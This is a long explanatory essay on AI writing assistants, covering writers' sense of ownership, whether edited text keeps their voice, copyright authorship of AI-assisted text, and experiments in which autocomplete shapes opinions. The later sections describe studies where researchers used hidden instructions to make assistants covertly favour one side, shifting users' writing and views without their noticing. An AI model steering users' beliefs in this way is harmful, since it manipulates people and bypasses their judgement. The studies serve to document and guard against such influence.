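The main weakness is that Zhang and colleagues tied each kind of help to a different task. Participants always had help with the proposal and the cover letter, and never used AI for the partnership email. People may feel less attached to a proposal for an invented feature, so some of the drop may have nothing to do with AI. The researchers acknowledge this and describe their results as effects of each pairing of task and tool. They defend the design by arguing that people want different help with different genres. This is true, but it doesn't make the effect of the help easier to isolate.

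The direction of the result is still believable. It agrees with the postcard experiments and with the constituent emails, where people who received full drafts felt that they had played a smaller part than people who received sentences. The size of the effect is much less certain. The researchers recommend short suggestions given on request, but the experiment cannot show that these are better for ownership than long or unrequested ones, because every assisted writer received short suggestions on request.

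### Emma and the writing sample

Presenting the AI as a coach did not prevent the loss. Among people whose suggestions the researchers had not matched to their own style, ownership fell by 1.23 points with Emma and 1.15 with the plain button, which is no real difference. Emma looks slightly better in the table, but the figures there for both versions include people who had matched suggestions.

But Emma was a coach mainly in name. Like the plain version, it was instructed to continue the letter with exactly one sentence, with some extra guidance about tone and audience. It gave no feedback on vague paragraphs, nor any questions about what writers had achieved in their last job. The experiment therefore shows that calling a sentence generator a coach doesn't help, but it didn't test whether actual coaching, with no wording supplied, would do better.

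For style matching, half the participants submitted a sample of their earlier writing. GPT-4o summarised the sample in five points, covering features such as tone, sentence structure and word choice, and the researchers added this summary to the instructions for every suggestion. Suggestions made without a sample tended to include phrases like "leverage my technical expertise and innovative mindset". Those made with one reflected some of the writer's style, sometimes with odd results. One participant who had submitted a story about gardening ended up with a cover letter that compared a software tool to "breaths of fresh air revitalizing weary landscapes".

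Overall, the group that gave samples scored 0.43 points higher on ownership. But that figure averages over all three tasks, including the email, for which there were no suggestions to match. From the detailed results, the gain for each task was:

(0.10 for the email + 0.34 for the proposal + 0.86 for the cover letter) ÷ 3 ≈ 0.43

Only the gain for the cover letter was statistically reliable. For that task, giving a sample cut the gap with the unassisted email from 1.23 points to 0.47. The experiment's main weakness does not affect this finding, because people were randomly assigned to give a sample or not, and the comparison is between people doing the same task.

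A smaller problem with that study is that people who had handed over their writing presumably expected the suggestions to suit them, and this expectation may explain part of the result. Draxler and colleagues guarded against this by collecting writing from everyone and telling everyone that the AI was personalised, but training it on the writing of only half. They found no benefit from actual personalisation. Their groups had just 15 people each and their model was older, so the two results may not conflict. Still, believing that a tool is personalised may matter as much as whether it is. Whether edited text measurably resembles the writer's style is a separate question from whether it feels like theirs.

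### Suggestions with the wrong manner

Kadoma, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2024) found in *The Role of Inclusion, Control, and Ownership in Workplace AI-Mediated Communication* that the style of AI suggestions can also reduce writers' sense of ownership. They analysed emails from 738 Americans asking an imaginary manager for a promotion. Some participants wrote unaided, and the rest received inline completions of up to 20 words from GPT-4. The researchers had instructed the model to sound either self-assured or hesitant, and the participants did not choose the style.

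About 61% of people with hesitant completions said they felt "a lot" or "a great deal" of control over the writing, compared with 48 or 49% of those with self-assured ones. The pattern was similar for feeling that the message was theirs, at 54 to 56% with hesitant completions and 41 to 44% with self-assured ones. The researchers had expected the self-assured style to suit men better than other people, but found no such difference.

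One explanation is that people given self-assured suggestions used more AI text. A confident tone suits a request for promotion, and these people let the AI write 55% of their characters, compared with 45% in the hesitant group. The more useful the suggestions were, the more people used them and the less they felt in charge. But in a later analysis that accounted for how much AI text each person had used, the self-assured style was still associated with a somewhat lower score, so the amount of AI text isn't the whole explanation.

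That analysis also brought in inclusion, which Kadoma and colleagues define as the sense that a tool reflects people like oneself. They measured it by agreement, from 1 to 5, with two statements: that the assistant "was made for people like me" and that it sounded like the participant's own writing. They then averaged the answers about control and ownership into a single score, which they call agency, also from 1 to 5. For participants other than men, the estimated change in that score between using no AI text and using nothing else was

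−3.45 + 0.67 × inclusion

At an inclusion score of 2, relying wholly on the AI is associated with a loss of about 2.1 points, which is large on a five-point scale. At a score of 5, the loss almost disappears. The losses are slightly smaller for men.

In a workplace, this would mean that the same writing tool reduces some employees' sense of control much more than others'. But the researchers call the analysis exploratory, and the measures overlap. A person who says that the assistant sounded like them will naturally say the same of the message, and that second answer is part of the score that inclusion is supposed to explain. People answered all the questions together after writing, so a general good or bad impression of the tool could have affected every answer. The unaided group didn't answer the ownership questions, so the experiment compares one style of help with another and can't show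 how much either reduced people's sense of ownership compared with writing alone.

### What the law counts as writing

Copyright law has had to decide who wrote a text without relying on how anyone feels about it. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025), using AI to assist human creativity doesn't affect protection, but using it as a stand-in for human creativity can. The same system can be used either way, so the distinction depends on how a person uses it. Few people will ever need copyright in a text message, but this reasoning applies to messages as well as novels.

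The Office objects that prompts state an idea and leave its expression to the machine. As an example, it asked Google's Gemini for a picture of a cat in a robe and glasses, smoking a pipe and reading the Sunday newspaper. The prompt ran to several lines, but the system still had to choose the cat's breed, pose and expression, and it added a human hand that the prompt hadn't requested. Similarly, a parent who types "tell my ex the late pickups have to stop" supplies the idea of the message and leaves the wording to the AI.

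In the Office's view, repeatedly rewriting the prompt doesn't change this, because copyright protects original expression, not effort. The Office also rejects "authorship by adoption," the theory that a person becomes the author of an output by accepting it. One law professor compared this to going to a gallery to look for a painting of an elephant at sunset, since a person who finds one there didn't paint it.

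People keep copyright in their own text where it remains perceptible in the output, and in changes they make to AI text if those changes are creative enough. If a tool polishes a long letter but keeps most of the writer's sentences, the writer is still the author of those sentences. The calm pickup message keeps the facts from the parent's draft but hardly any of its expression, and copyright doesn't cover facts, so the parent would probably own very little of the message.

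| What the writer does | Felt ownership | Copyright Office |
|---|---|---|
| Picks one of several AI texts | No reliable gain over receiving just one (Draxler and colleagues) | Choosing a single output is not authorship |
| Changes a few words of an AI text | More control, but no reliable gain in ownership (Draxler and colleagues) | Protects the changes if they are creative enough, never the AI's words |
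| Supplies a writing sample for the AI to imitate | Clear gain in one of two assisted tasks (Zhang and colleagues) | Describing a style is an instruction, so probably no authorship |
| Puts more work into prompting | Tends to rise with effort | Effort is irrelevant |

In the first two rows, writers' feelings and the law roughly agree. They differ on imitation and effort. A sentence feels more like the writer's own if it matches their style or took twenty attempts, but the writer didn't compose it in either case.

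The Office's position is not a statute, and it applies only to American law. The Office also says its conclusion might change if better technology one day gives users enough control through prompts. In March 2026 the Supreme Court declined to review *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, which left in place a ruling against copyright for an image that its owner described as made by a computer alone (Mills, 2026, *Supreme Court Lets Stand Ruling That Bars AI Copyright*). Messages that a person and a model wrote together are still judged case by case.

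None of this affects who is responsible for a message. The parent is still the only person who asked the question about Friday, even if they have no copyright in it.

### A harm, or an honest answer?

A person who lets a model write a third of an email and then says that it feels less like their own is giving a sensible answer, though Zhang and colleagues treat the drop in ownership scores as a harm that designers should reduce. In their experiment, AI supplied about 30% of the words, and ownership fell by between 14 and 17% of the length of the scale. The two percentages measure different things, but nothing here suggests that people underrated their ownership. In the postcard experiments, participants who said that a text by GPT-3 should belong to the AI described the situation correctly.

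If people's sense of ownership accurately reflects how much of the work they did, restoring it without changing who does the work would make it less accurate. Providing a writing sample may have had this effect. People who gave one felt more ownership, even though they took about five percentage points more of their text from the AI.

A kinder interpretation is that "mine" can mean "what I would have said" as well as "what I composed". If the sample led the model to sentences that the writer would have come up with anyway, given another ten minutes, then the writer was right to recognise them as their own. The experiment can't settle this, because it doesn't compare the accepted sentences with what the same people write unaided when making the same point. The weary landscapes in the cover letter suggest that a sentence can match a writer's style even if no applicant would have written it.

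A weaker feeling of ownership seems harmful when the writing is part of what the sender wants to give. Someone who uses AI to write to a girlfriend's grandmother may send a better letter but lose the satisfaction of having found the words. Feeling detached from a routine reply such as "Thanks, received" matters little. It would also be harmful if people took less care over messages that don't feel like their own, since they are still responsible for what they send.

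High ownership doesn't prove that a message is good, either. The parent fully owns "You are so selfish" by any measure, and might be glad of a little distance from it. Designers therefore have reason to treat the ownership score mainly as a sign of whether the writer knows the text, has put thought into it and is ready to stand by it. Aiming directly for a higher score invites shortcuts, such as a friendly persona or a label saying "in your voice", that could increase the feeling of ownership without increasing the writer's contribution.

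It is still unknown whether feeling that a text is one's own affects how people act afterwards. These experiments ended when participants had finished their texts and questionnaires, so they didn't test whether a parent who feels less ownership of a promise about Friday is less likely to keep it.

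## Whether assisted text still sounds like the writer

Voice is the wording and style that make a text sound like a particular person. Voice and ownership can each exist without the other. A parent who spends an evening on a stiff letter to the family court will feel that the letter is theirs, even though no friend would recognise them in it. A model that has read a hundred of the parent's text messages might produce "50 mins late AGAIN. Unreal", which sounds just like the parent even though they had no part in writing it.

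The calm rewrite of the pickup message probably doesn't sound like the parent, whatever they feel about it. It drops the capitals, the bluntness and both contractions ("can't" and "don't"). Researchers can count some of these features, so they can check whether a text resembles someone's other writing without asking that person.

### Measuring a resemblance

The researcher collects writing the person did without help, turns each text into a list of numbers, and measures how similar the lists are. The simplest lists show how often the writer uses features that can be counted. In *Voice Under Revision* (2026), van Nuenen uses 13 markers, including contractions, commas, dashes, first-person pronouns, and function words such as "the" and "of", which people use whatever the topic.

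Suppose a researcher counts only two habits, and gets these invented figures:

| Text | Contractions per 100 words | Commas per 100 words |
|---|---|---|
| The parent's usual messages | 6 | 3 |
| An AI rewrite | 1 | 6 |
| The rewrite after the parent edits it | 3 | 5 |

A common way to compare two such lists, a and b, is cosine similarity, which equals 1 when the habits occur in exactly the same proportions:

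similarity = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂) ÷ (√(a₁² + a₂²) × √(b₁² + b₂²))

This gives a similarity of (6×1 + 3×6) ÷ (√45 × √37), or about 0.59, between the parent's usual messages and the AI rewrite. After the parent edits the rewrite, its similarity to their usual messages rises to 0.84, but the edited text is still closer to the AI rewrite, at 0.93.

Two habits are far too few to identify a writer. Many researchers now use a neural network that turns a text into a much longer list of numbers. Its developers train it on texts by known authors so that two texts by the same person get similar lists, even on different topics. This method picks up patterns that researchers didn't think to count, but the numbers aren't labelled, so a similarity score doesn't show which habits changed.

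### Editing an AI draft into one's own style

In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026) used a network of this kind to test whether people can put their own style into an AI draft. They recruited 100 people and analysed the work of 81. Each participant chose six of eight writing tasks for which style tends to matter, such as wedding vows or an apology letter. Participants did two on their own. For the other four, they listed some details, OpenAI's o4-mini turned these into a draft of about 150 words, and they spent at least two minutes editing it to reflect their personal style.

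The researchers first checked how well the network could match unaided texts by the same person. Given one of a person's texts and 81 candidates, it ranked that person's other text first 45% of the time, compared with about 1% for guessing. That is good for such short texts, but far too low to identify a writer reliably.

These are the estimated averages for tasks where writers gave personal style the highest possible importance, as they did for about four in five of the drafts:

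| Similarity to | Before editing | After editing |
|---|---|---|
| The writer's own unaided texts | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| AI texts | 0.73 | 0.69 |

Editing closed about two-fifths of the gap, but the text was still clearly closer to AI writing. The edits moved each draft further towards its editor's style than towards other people's, so they did more than make it sound generally human. The score of 0.56 is not as poor as it looks, because a person's own vows and apologies also differ from each other and wouldn't score 1.

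The participants had more reason to edit than most people. The researchers had told them that a bonus depended on keeping a consistent style, and excluded anyone who never changed a draft. But nobody was going to hear the vows, and participants might have worked harder on them for a real wedding.

The writers didn't seem to notice what remained of the AI's style. They rated their edited texts just as representative of their personal style as the texts they had written alone. Their ratings of the AI drafts and edited texts correlated only weakly with the measured similarity (0.24).

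They may have missed some of the signs of AI. They removed only 23% of the 254 em dashes in the drafts, although many people now take the em dash as a sign of AI. They removed less well-known favourites of the model, such as "guiding" and "exploring", only twice each. Or the network may respond to things that writers don't regard as their style. One participant added two lines containing a typo and two commas with no space after them, and the similarity to their own writing rose from 0.57 to 0.80. When the researchers corrected these errors, it fell to 0.70. The missing spaces do help to identify this writer, who produced six of the 13 in everyone's unaided texts.

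Making a text more personal does not always make it sound more like the writer, either. One participant changed the spelling of an apology letter to British English and admitted to "causing a bit of a scene in the restaurant", and the similarity rose by 0.20. Another changed "My love" to "My soon to be husband" in a set of vows but left most of the draft alone, and the similarity fell slightly. The second writer may have been right to make the change, but the similarity score is a poor measure of that.

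Afterwards, 58 of the 81 said they would like to write this way in future when style mattered. Another 20 would rather write alone, and three would use the AI's text unedited. Baumler and colleagues suggest that tools could point out the remaining traces of AI style, but they see a risk to autonomy, since such a tool would define for people what it means to sound like themselves.

### Asking the model to keep the voice

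Many people would rather add "keep my voice" to the prompt than edit the result themselves. In March 2026 van Nuenen tested a similar instruction on 300 personal stories, including Reddit posts and transcripts of spoken recollections. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each rewrote every story three times, using a different prompt each time. The first prompt asked them to improve the story, the second only to rewrite it, and the third to improve it while preserving the author's voice and emotional tone.

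When the models were prompted to improve the writing, each of the 13 markers moved in the same direction for all three models. On average, contractions fell by 31% and first-person pronouns by 9%, while commas rose by 67%. The share of stories with at least one dash rose from 26% to 72%. One writer's "I can't stop crying" became "I cannot stop crying", which means the same but sounds calmer.

Asking the models to keep the author's voice reduced the average change by only 32%. It more than halved the increases in word length and emotional vocabulary, but did little to restore first-person pronouns and function words. The models still cut words like "because", so the narrators explained their reasons less.

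The instruction to preserve the writer's voice could backfire. In one story, the writer noticed that a stranger online had changed their name to "disgusting trash" and wrote, "I became worried". Claude's version changed this to "Something inside me shifted." Claude seems to have treated the instruction as a request for more literary prose.

These stories averaged 244 words, much longer than most text messages, and van Nuenen didn't test which changes readers notice. Still, the method resembles what a rewriting tool does with the parent's draft, and the results suggest that a "keep my voice" button would reduce the problem but not solve it.

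If a tool moves everyone's writing in the same direction, it also makes individuals harder to recognise. In van Nuenen's stories, contractions fell in the transcripts of speech but rose slightly in recollections that were already formal, so both seemed to move towards the same register. A program that compared only style picked the correct original from 300 candidates for 14.3% of the stories "improved" by GPT-5.4, 1.7% of Claude's and 1.0% of Gemini's. Guessing would be right 0.3% of the time.

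Human editing doesn't fully undo this. Baumler and colleagues found that people's edited drafts resembled other people's edited drafts more than they resembled their own unaided writing. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) compared students' revisions of their own essays with AI revisions of the same essays and saw a similar pattern. The students made smaller changes in various directions, while the AI changed the essays in a similar direction, even when the prompt asked for minimal edits. That comparison concerns meaning more than style. In a separate experiment, the same researchers found that people who let AI write much of an essay were more likely to say it wasn't in their voice, though these people had chosen how much to use it.

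### What writers call authentic

For professional writers, sounding like oneself is only part of being authentic. Hwang, Liao and colleagues interviewed 19 of them in 2023, including novelists, a poet and a screenwriter, for *It was 80% me, 20% AI* (2024). Some defined authenticity as a recognisable style, and one compared a writer's voice to a fingerprint. Others said the words had to come from the writer. But most cared chiefly about whether the writing came from their own experience and feelings. A romance writer doubted that ChatGPT could write authentically about being Asian American, because it could only assemble the story from other people's accounts.

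By that standard, a message could copy the parent's style perfectly and still be inauthentic. The detail "Josie sat on the step with her bag" matters because the parent saw it. If a model had invented it to make the complaint more vivid, matching the parent's punctuation wouldn't make the message authentic.

Most of the writers still accepted AI-assisted work as authentic if they had contributed more than the AI. They judged contribution by what one called "content gatekeeping", actively deciding what goes in, rather than by word count. They thought AI did the least harm in the "fuzzy area" between a first idea and a developed one, when they were still working out what to say. Gatekeeping is a reasonable standard, but it depends on the writer paying attention, and a parent who presses "Apply to Draft" after a glance has hardly decided what goes in.

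Professional writers mostly address strangers, but a co-parent or an old friend can compare a new message with years of earlier ones. Style may therefore matter more in personal messages than these interviews suggest.

### When a tool rephrases a feeling

*Rewriting the Self* (Yang, Yessenbayev and colleagues, 2026) reports a summer 2024 study in which 28 people, nearly all graduate students, wrote about a recent stressful experience. GPT-4o then rewrote each account more constructively, still in the first person. The researchers had told the model to keep each person's writing style.

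| Average change after reading the AI version | |
|---|---|
| Negative feelings (1 to 5) | −0.61 |
| Fit with the person's current self (1 to 5) | −1.29 |
| Fit with the self they aspire to be (1 to 5) | +0.61 |
| Ownership of the text (1 to 5) | −1.93 |

Participants felt somewhat better but recognised themselves less in the rewritten text. The study had no comparison group, so the rewriting may not be the only reason they felt better. Their weaker sense of recognition is easier to attribute to the rewriting, because they could explain what had gone wrong. One had described her worry in detail up to the last moment, and complained that the AI "smoothed over all the jagged parts I wanted to keep". Others found the tone too grand or too healthy.

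Some participants liked the result and recognized themselves in it. One was amazed by the word "often", which captured a grey area that a flat "I don't" would have missed. Others read the text as the words of another, more positive self, which could be inspiring or alienating, and some treated it as advice from an outsider.

Much of the problem was that the AI wrote in the first person. When it wrote resolutions beginning with "I", one participant asked, "Why are you trying to be me?" Another was open to suggestions in a different voice "as long as it doesn't pretend to be me". People expect a sentence that starts with "I feel" to be exactly right, but they can accept or ignore a friend's guess about how they feel.

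This tool was designed to change how people saw their problems, which is more ambitious than adjusting the tone of an email, and its output wasn't meant to be sent to anyone. But tone tools do something similar on a smaller scale. In the calm pickup message, a child crying on a step becomes a child who "found the wait upsetting". If a tool suggests a feeling the parent hasn't expressed, it would probably be better to address the suggestion to the parent as "you" than to write it into the draft as "I".

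### Tools that imitate the writer

The obvious remedy is to give the model a sample of the person's writing to imitate. Hwang and colleagues had each writer compose one short passage with a version of GPT-4 that had seen 200 words of their work and another with a version that hadn't. The writers didn't learn which was which until the end.

Most of the 19 writers preferred the personalised version, partly because it needed less correction. Many also worried that they would accept more suggestions from it. The logs showed no reliable difference between the versions in how often writers asked for suggestions or accepted them, though with so few people the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. A few writers did behave very differently with the two versions, including one who accepted 71% of the personalised suggestions and 20% of the others. Thirty readers compared assisted passages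 by six of the writers with the same writers' solo work and saw no difference in how well the two versions preserved the writer's voice.

When Zhang and colleagues gave their system samples of people's writing, people felt more ownership of the text, but a larger share of it came from the AI. The researchers say that the suggestions matched people's formality and rhythm, but their example of a good fit is less convincing. Given someone's personal statement for graduate school, the system suggested "I thrive in dynamic environments where innovation meets impact", which could have come from almost anyone's cover letter. The system summarizes each sample in five points, which can describe a register but would probably miss a habit like leaving out the space after a comma.

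Whether personalisation helps overall depends on two quantities. As a rough model,

departure from the writer's voice = share of AI wording × distance of that wording from the writer's habits

If giving the AI a writing sample raises its share of the text from 30% to 35%, the whole text still ends up closer to the writer's voice as long as the sample reduces the distance between the AI's words and that voice by more than a seventh. That seems achievable, but neither experiment compared the finished texts with the writers' unaided style, as Baumler and colleagues did. The choice of sample also matters, because the parent presumably writes differently to a friend, a teacher and an ex, and a tool trained on messages to friends might make the pickup complaint too chatty.

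A tool that imitates a writer well also gives them less reason to stop and check its wording, so they may accept suggestions without reading them. Many of Hwang and colleagues' writers felt they had contributed more with the generic tool, because its suggestions kept needing revision.

Even people who revise suggestions may change only the wording. In *Reactive Writers* (2026), participants edited the suggestions they had accepted to preserve their own voice, but often kept the AI's framing. The parent could do the same by changing "Please let me know in advance if you are delayed" to "Just text me if you're running late, ok?" The sentence would then sound like them, but it would still be a polite request instead of the threat they had originally written.

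## Whether suggestions change what people think and say

Suppose the parent types "If you can't manage five o'clock," and presses Tab to accept the completion "please let me know in advance", because it sounds fair. They were angry enough to cancel Friday, but now they have stopped thinking about it without having decided either way.

The parent had full control of the interface, since they could refuse, edit or undo everything. But autonomy also requires that what they say rest on their own judgement of what is worth saying. Another parent who had already decided against the threat, and only wanted a civil way to finish the sentence, would lose no autonomy by pressing Tab, even though the keystroke and the message would be the same.

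Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) draw a related distinction in *Who's in Charge?*, an analysis of conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. They count people as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't true to their own values, or their actions don't fit those values. Someone can act effectively and still be disempowered if the values behind the action aren't theirs. This standard concerns the result rather than how people reached it, so the first parent would meet it if a polite request happens to fit their values. The parent would still fall short of the stricter standard of autonomy, because they didn't use their own judgement to reach the request.

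Some argue that optional suggestions can reduce autonomy. On this view, a suggestion often appears before the writer has settled on a thought, and it narrows what they go on to consider. Agreeing with a finished sentence is easier than composing one, so people accept wording they wouldn't have chosen. They also don't notice the influence, so they have no reason to resist it. If all this is true, a writer who is free to reject every suggestion can still send something they never judged for themselves. Most of the evidence comes from experiments with assistants that researchers had deliberately biased.

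### An assistant with an opinion

Jakesch and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people in the United States to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote without suggestions. The rest saw inline completions from GPT-3 about a second and a half after they paused. Hidden instructions made the completions favour social media for half of these people and criticise it for the other half. When a writer argued strongly for the opposite view, the completions tended to adopt it, so the researchers inserted a further instruction just before the writer's latest sentence.

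Independent judges then labelled the sentences. People with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as unaided writers to argue that social media is good, and the critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. Convenience explains part of this. On a scale from −1 (bad for society) to 1 (good), the writing of people who finished in under 160 seconds moved 0.38 towards the assistant's side, compared with 0.20 for people who took four to six minutes. But four minutes is plenty of time to write five sentences, so haste can't explain the whole effect.

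In a survey afterwards, 45% of people who had used the favourable assistant said that social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. To compare the change in opinion with the change in writing, one can divide each by how much people normally vary:

d = difference between group averages ÷ standard deviation

The effect size (d) was 0.5 for the writing (0.29 ÷ 0.58) and about 0.2 for the opinions. The suggestions therefore changed what people wrote much more than what they believed, as one would expect if some people accepted sentences that hadn't convinced them.

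The researchers didn't measure opinions beforehand, because stating a view might have committed people to it. Instead, they asked at the end what participants had thought before they started, and found that the assistant had affected those answers too, by 14% of a standard deviation. This suggests that some people remembered their old opinion as closer to their new one than it was. It doesn't undermine the main comparison, since random assignment should have made the groups alike at the start.

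### The 2026 experiments

Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and others published two further experiments in *Science Advances* in March 2026. According to *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026), 1,485 people in the first experiment wrote about standardised testing in education. Some wrote unaided, some were given completions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5 that favoured testing, and others read a list of the AI's arguments before writing but had no completions.

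On a scale from 1 to 5, people who wrote with AI completions ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's position than people who wrote unaided. That is roughly as if half of them had moved one step, for example from "not sure" to a mild yes. Giving people a list of arguments had a weaker effect, so the arguments alone probably don't explain the shift.

The second experiment measured starting opinions, which the first had not. Its 1,097 participants gave their views weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The assistant, now running on GPT-4, leaned liberal on some topics and conservative on others. The views of people who wrote with the assistant moved towards its position, while the views of those who wrote without it did not change.

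The suggestions were blunt. In an example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, a participant typed "In my view" and the auto-complete suggested that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the Eighth Amendment.

The researchers warned some people about the bias before they wrote and told others about it right after. Neither reduced the shift. "Nothing helped," said Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*. Williams-Ceci suspects that a warning may work only if it appears beside the biased suggestion, but the team hasn't tested this yet. A general notice that "AI can make mistakes" seems unlikely to protect people much.

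In the first experiment, about 30% of the participants who could accept suggestions accepted none. Dolan reports that their attitudes shifted as well. Williams-Ceci's statement is less exact: "attitudes shifted even including participants who did not actually accept the suggestions." This may mean only that the average still shifted when the analysis included them. If their attitudes did shift, the result is striking, because people who reject sentences that support testing are presumably more sceptical of it to begin with.

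It is also unclear why attitudes shifted. Williams-Ceci mentions three possibilities: people may adjust their attitude to match what they have written, infer their attitude from it, or find the assistant's points easier to bring to mind. The third most easily fits people who accepted no suggestions, since the other two would require the suggestions to have changed what they typed themselves. The experiments weren't designed to decide between these explanations.

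### Reading instead of thinking

*Reactive Writers*, by researchers including Jakesch and Naaman, examines what happens while people write. The researchers had 19 people write about social media with a biased assistant, then replayed each session and asked what the person had been thinking at particular moments. They also analysed 1,291 writing sessions, 462 of them without AI. The 1,291 sessions came from the 2023 experiment, so they add detail to the earlier result but don't replicate it.

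The interviews support the claim that suggestions come too early. When people paused to plan a sentence, the pause triggered a suggestion. One participant, a trained writer, said, "Now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence," and began typing fast enough to stop suggestions from appearing. People were asking themselves whether they agreed with a sentence about social media instead of what they thought about the subject.

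People with the assistant accepted about 31% of their text from it but finished only about 7.5% sooner. Suggestions were on their screens for 109 to 112 seconds of a session of about 250 seconds. The researchers estimated from unaided writers' pauses that those writers would have had suggestions on screen for only 72 seconds. They attributed the difference, about a sixth of the session, to evaluating suggestions, though some of it may have been waiting, because the text appeared letter by letter.

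If early suggestions displace people's own ideas, thinking first should help. Qin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Timing Matters*, had 60 people list reasons in support of a health claim, such as that urine doesn't soothe a jellyfish sting. Half could use GPT-4 from the beginning, and the others had to save three ideas of their own first. Those who started with GPT-4 produced ideas that overlapped more with the AI's (0.90 against 0.65 on the researchers' measure of shared vocabulary) and rated their autonomy lower (3.4 against 4.4 out of 7).

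Some of the difference in overlap was inevitable, since people can't copy ideas from an AI they haven't used yet. The autonomy ratings came from two statements about whether the person was writing and the AI assisting or the reverse, so they measure something closer to a sense of control than autonomy. Still, the experiment shows that writers can make sure at least some of the ideas are their own by writing them down before turning to AI, as Naaman told Science News he does. *Reactive Writers* recommends that designers use inline completions only when the writer's direction is already clear, and put anything that might change the topic or stance in a sidebar.

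Participants in those interviews said that judging a sentence took less effort than writing one, and they judged leniently. One had accepted suggestions that "just kind of didn't contradict what I was going to say". Another had planned to write mainly about the benefits of social media but accepted criticisms about fake news and harassment because "they weren't wrong". One read the first few suggestions in full, came to trust the assistant, and then started pressing Tab before reading to the end.

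People will accept far more suggestions if they check only for faults than if they ask whether the words are what they want to say. "Please let me know in advance" is reasonable and grammatical, so the parent could accept it without ever deciding that a request was enough.

However, writers didn't accept every suggestion. In the 2023 experiment, people wrote 63% of their sentences entirely by themselves, and about one in four accepted no suggestions. Three of the 19 people interviewed mostly found the assistant a nuisance. People whose views opposed the assistant's accepted fewer suggestions, so writers do filter suggestions by whether they agree with them, but only coarsely.

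### Whether suggestions narrow what people consider

People in the 2023 experiment followed the assistant's choice of topics as well as its opinion. The topics of addiction and distraction made up 18.6% of the critical assistant's suggestions and 14.5% of its users' final text. When people had seen at least one suggestion on a topic, the odds that they wrote about it were 3.97 times as high. Counting only text they had typed themselves, the odds were 1.65 times as high. A topic that would otherwise appear in 20% of essays would appear in about 50% at the first ratio and 29% at the second.

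But such figures probably exaggerate the assistant's influence, because a completion tool continues whatever the writer has started. Someone who begins a sentence about bullying will see suggestions about bullying. *Reactive Writers* acknowledges that its findings are not strictly causal.

Poddar, Sinha and colleagues (2023), in *AI Writing Assistants Influence Topic Choice in Self-Presentation*, avoided this problem by randomly assigning the topics the assistant favoured. They asked 200 people to introduce themselves to potential guests on a home-stay website, and analysed 192 of the introductions. The assistant's completions came from three versions of GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, each trained on Airbnb profile sentences about a different topic.

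| Average words written about | Assistant favouring interests | Assistant favouring work | Assistant favouring hospitality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interests and hobbies | 19.6 | 7.3 | 10.2 |
| Work and education | 5.6 | 14.3 | 6.2 |
| Hospitality and guests | 37.5 | 28.8 | 40.7 |

People wrote two to three times as much about their work or hobbies when the assistant favoured that subject. For those two subjects, the difference remained after the researchers controlled for how many suggested words people accepted, so seeing the suggestions probably had some effect on its own. How much people wrote about hospitality varied less, perhaps because everyone writing to guests has to mention it. The researchers who coded the topics knew which assistant each person had used, which is a weakness, but two of them coded independently and agreed 88% of the time.

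These results show that suggestions redirect attention, but not that people consider fewer things overall. In *Reactive Writers*, essays written with AI covered a narrower range of topics than unaided ones, but the researchers had built the assistants to argue one side. Qin and colleagues found no reliable difference between early and late AI use in how varied each person's ideas were.

Suggestions can also widen what people consider. Participants in *Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing* (2026) described connections they hadn't made on their own, though several warned that having the AI write out every suggestion could close off other directions too soon. *Towards Cognitive Process-Aware Proactive Writing Support* (2026) found that unrequested suggestions didn't weaken people's sense of ownership, although its researchers had expected them to. Their hypothesis is that people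 discard these suggestions easily because they have put no effort into a prompt, and so may explore more ideas. However, users often couldn't tell which suggestions they had requested.

Much therefore depends on whether the suggestions vary. A tool that sometimes proposed a firmer line could help the parent see options they had missed, but a tone tool that always proposes a softer one keeps drawing their attention to the same option.

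### What writers notice

Few people in the 2023 experiment noticed that the assistant's suggestions were one-sided. 10% of people whose views matched the suggestions found them unbalanced, as did 30% of those whose views didn't. In the 2026 experiments, roughly three-quarters of the people given AI suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced", and most said the assistant had not influenced their thinking.

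Any one of them may have been right, since the experiments measured average shifts, which don't show who changed. But the averages wouldn't have shifted if hardly anyone had changed, so many of them must have been wrong about themselves.

The feeling of control seems to make the influence harder to see. One person interviewed for *Reactive Writers* denied being influenced because they had turned down some of the suggestions. Another admitted, "I have deviated from my original neutral stance, but I was fine with it", because they could always take it back. Both were right that the interface let them reject or undo changes, but they could choose only among the ideas on the screen and had no way of noticing the ones that never appeared. The assistant could still set the subject when people rejected its suggestions, as when two people turned down positive ones and wrote arguments against them.

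Welzel and Vincent tried to make AI influence visible with an interface that shows people, as they write, how similar their text is to the AI's suggestion. In a follow-up study, people used the display to monitor how much they were reusing and to decide when to paraphrase. The display is more specific than a general warning, but text with a lower similarity score can still keep the AI's framing.

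### Friends, editors and second thoughts

Friends and editors change what people write too, and we don't usually think taking their advice makes someone less autonomous. Influence can also do good. The University of Chicago's *Who gets hired, paid and liked?* describes an experiment in which 672 people wrote evaluations of two closely matched job candidates, Jennifer and John. With neutral autocomplete suggestions, people offered Jennifer significantly less pay than John. When the suggestions about Jennifer included phrases such as "analytical and logical approach", the gap largely disappeared.

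The fairer pay offers are welcome, but they don't show that the evaluators exercised better judgement, because the offers depended on which phrases the researchers had loaded into the tool. An influence can lead to a good result and still bypass a person's judgement.

The comparison with friends shows that influence alone is not a loss of autonomy. But a friend usually hears what you want to say before commenting, and can explain the advice if you ask. A friend who finished your sentence every time you paused, always in the same direction, would also threaten your autonomy. None of these experiments included a human helper, so they can't show whether AI is a greater threat to autonomy than a person would be. AI does reach more people with the same bias. Naaman told Science News that 20,000 voters in Pennsylvania could be enough to change an election result.

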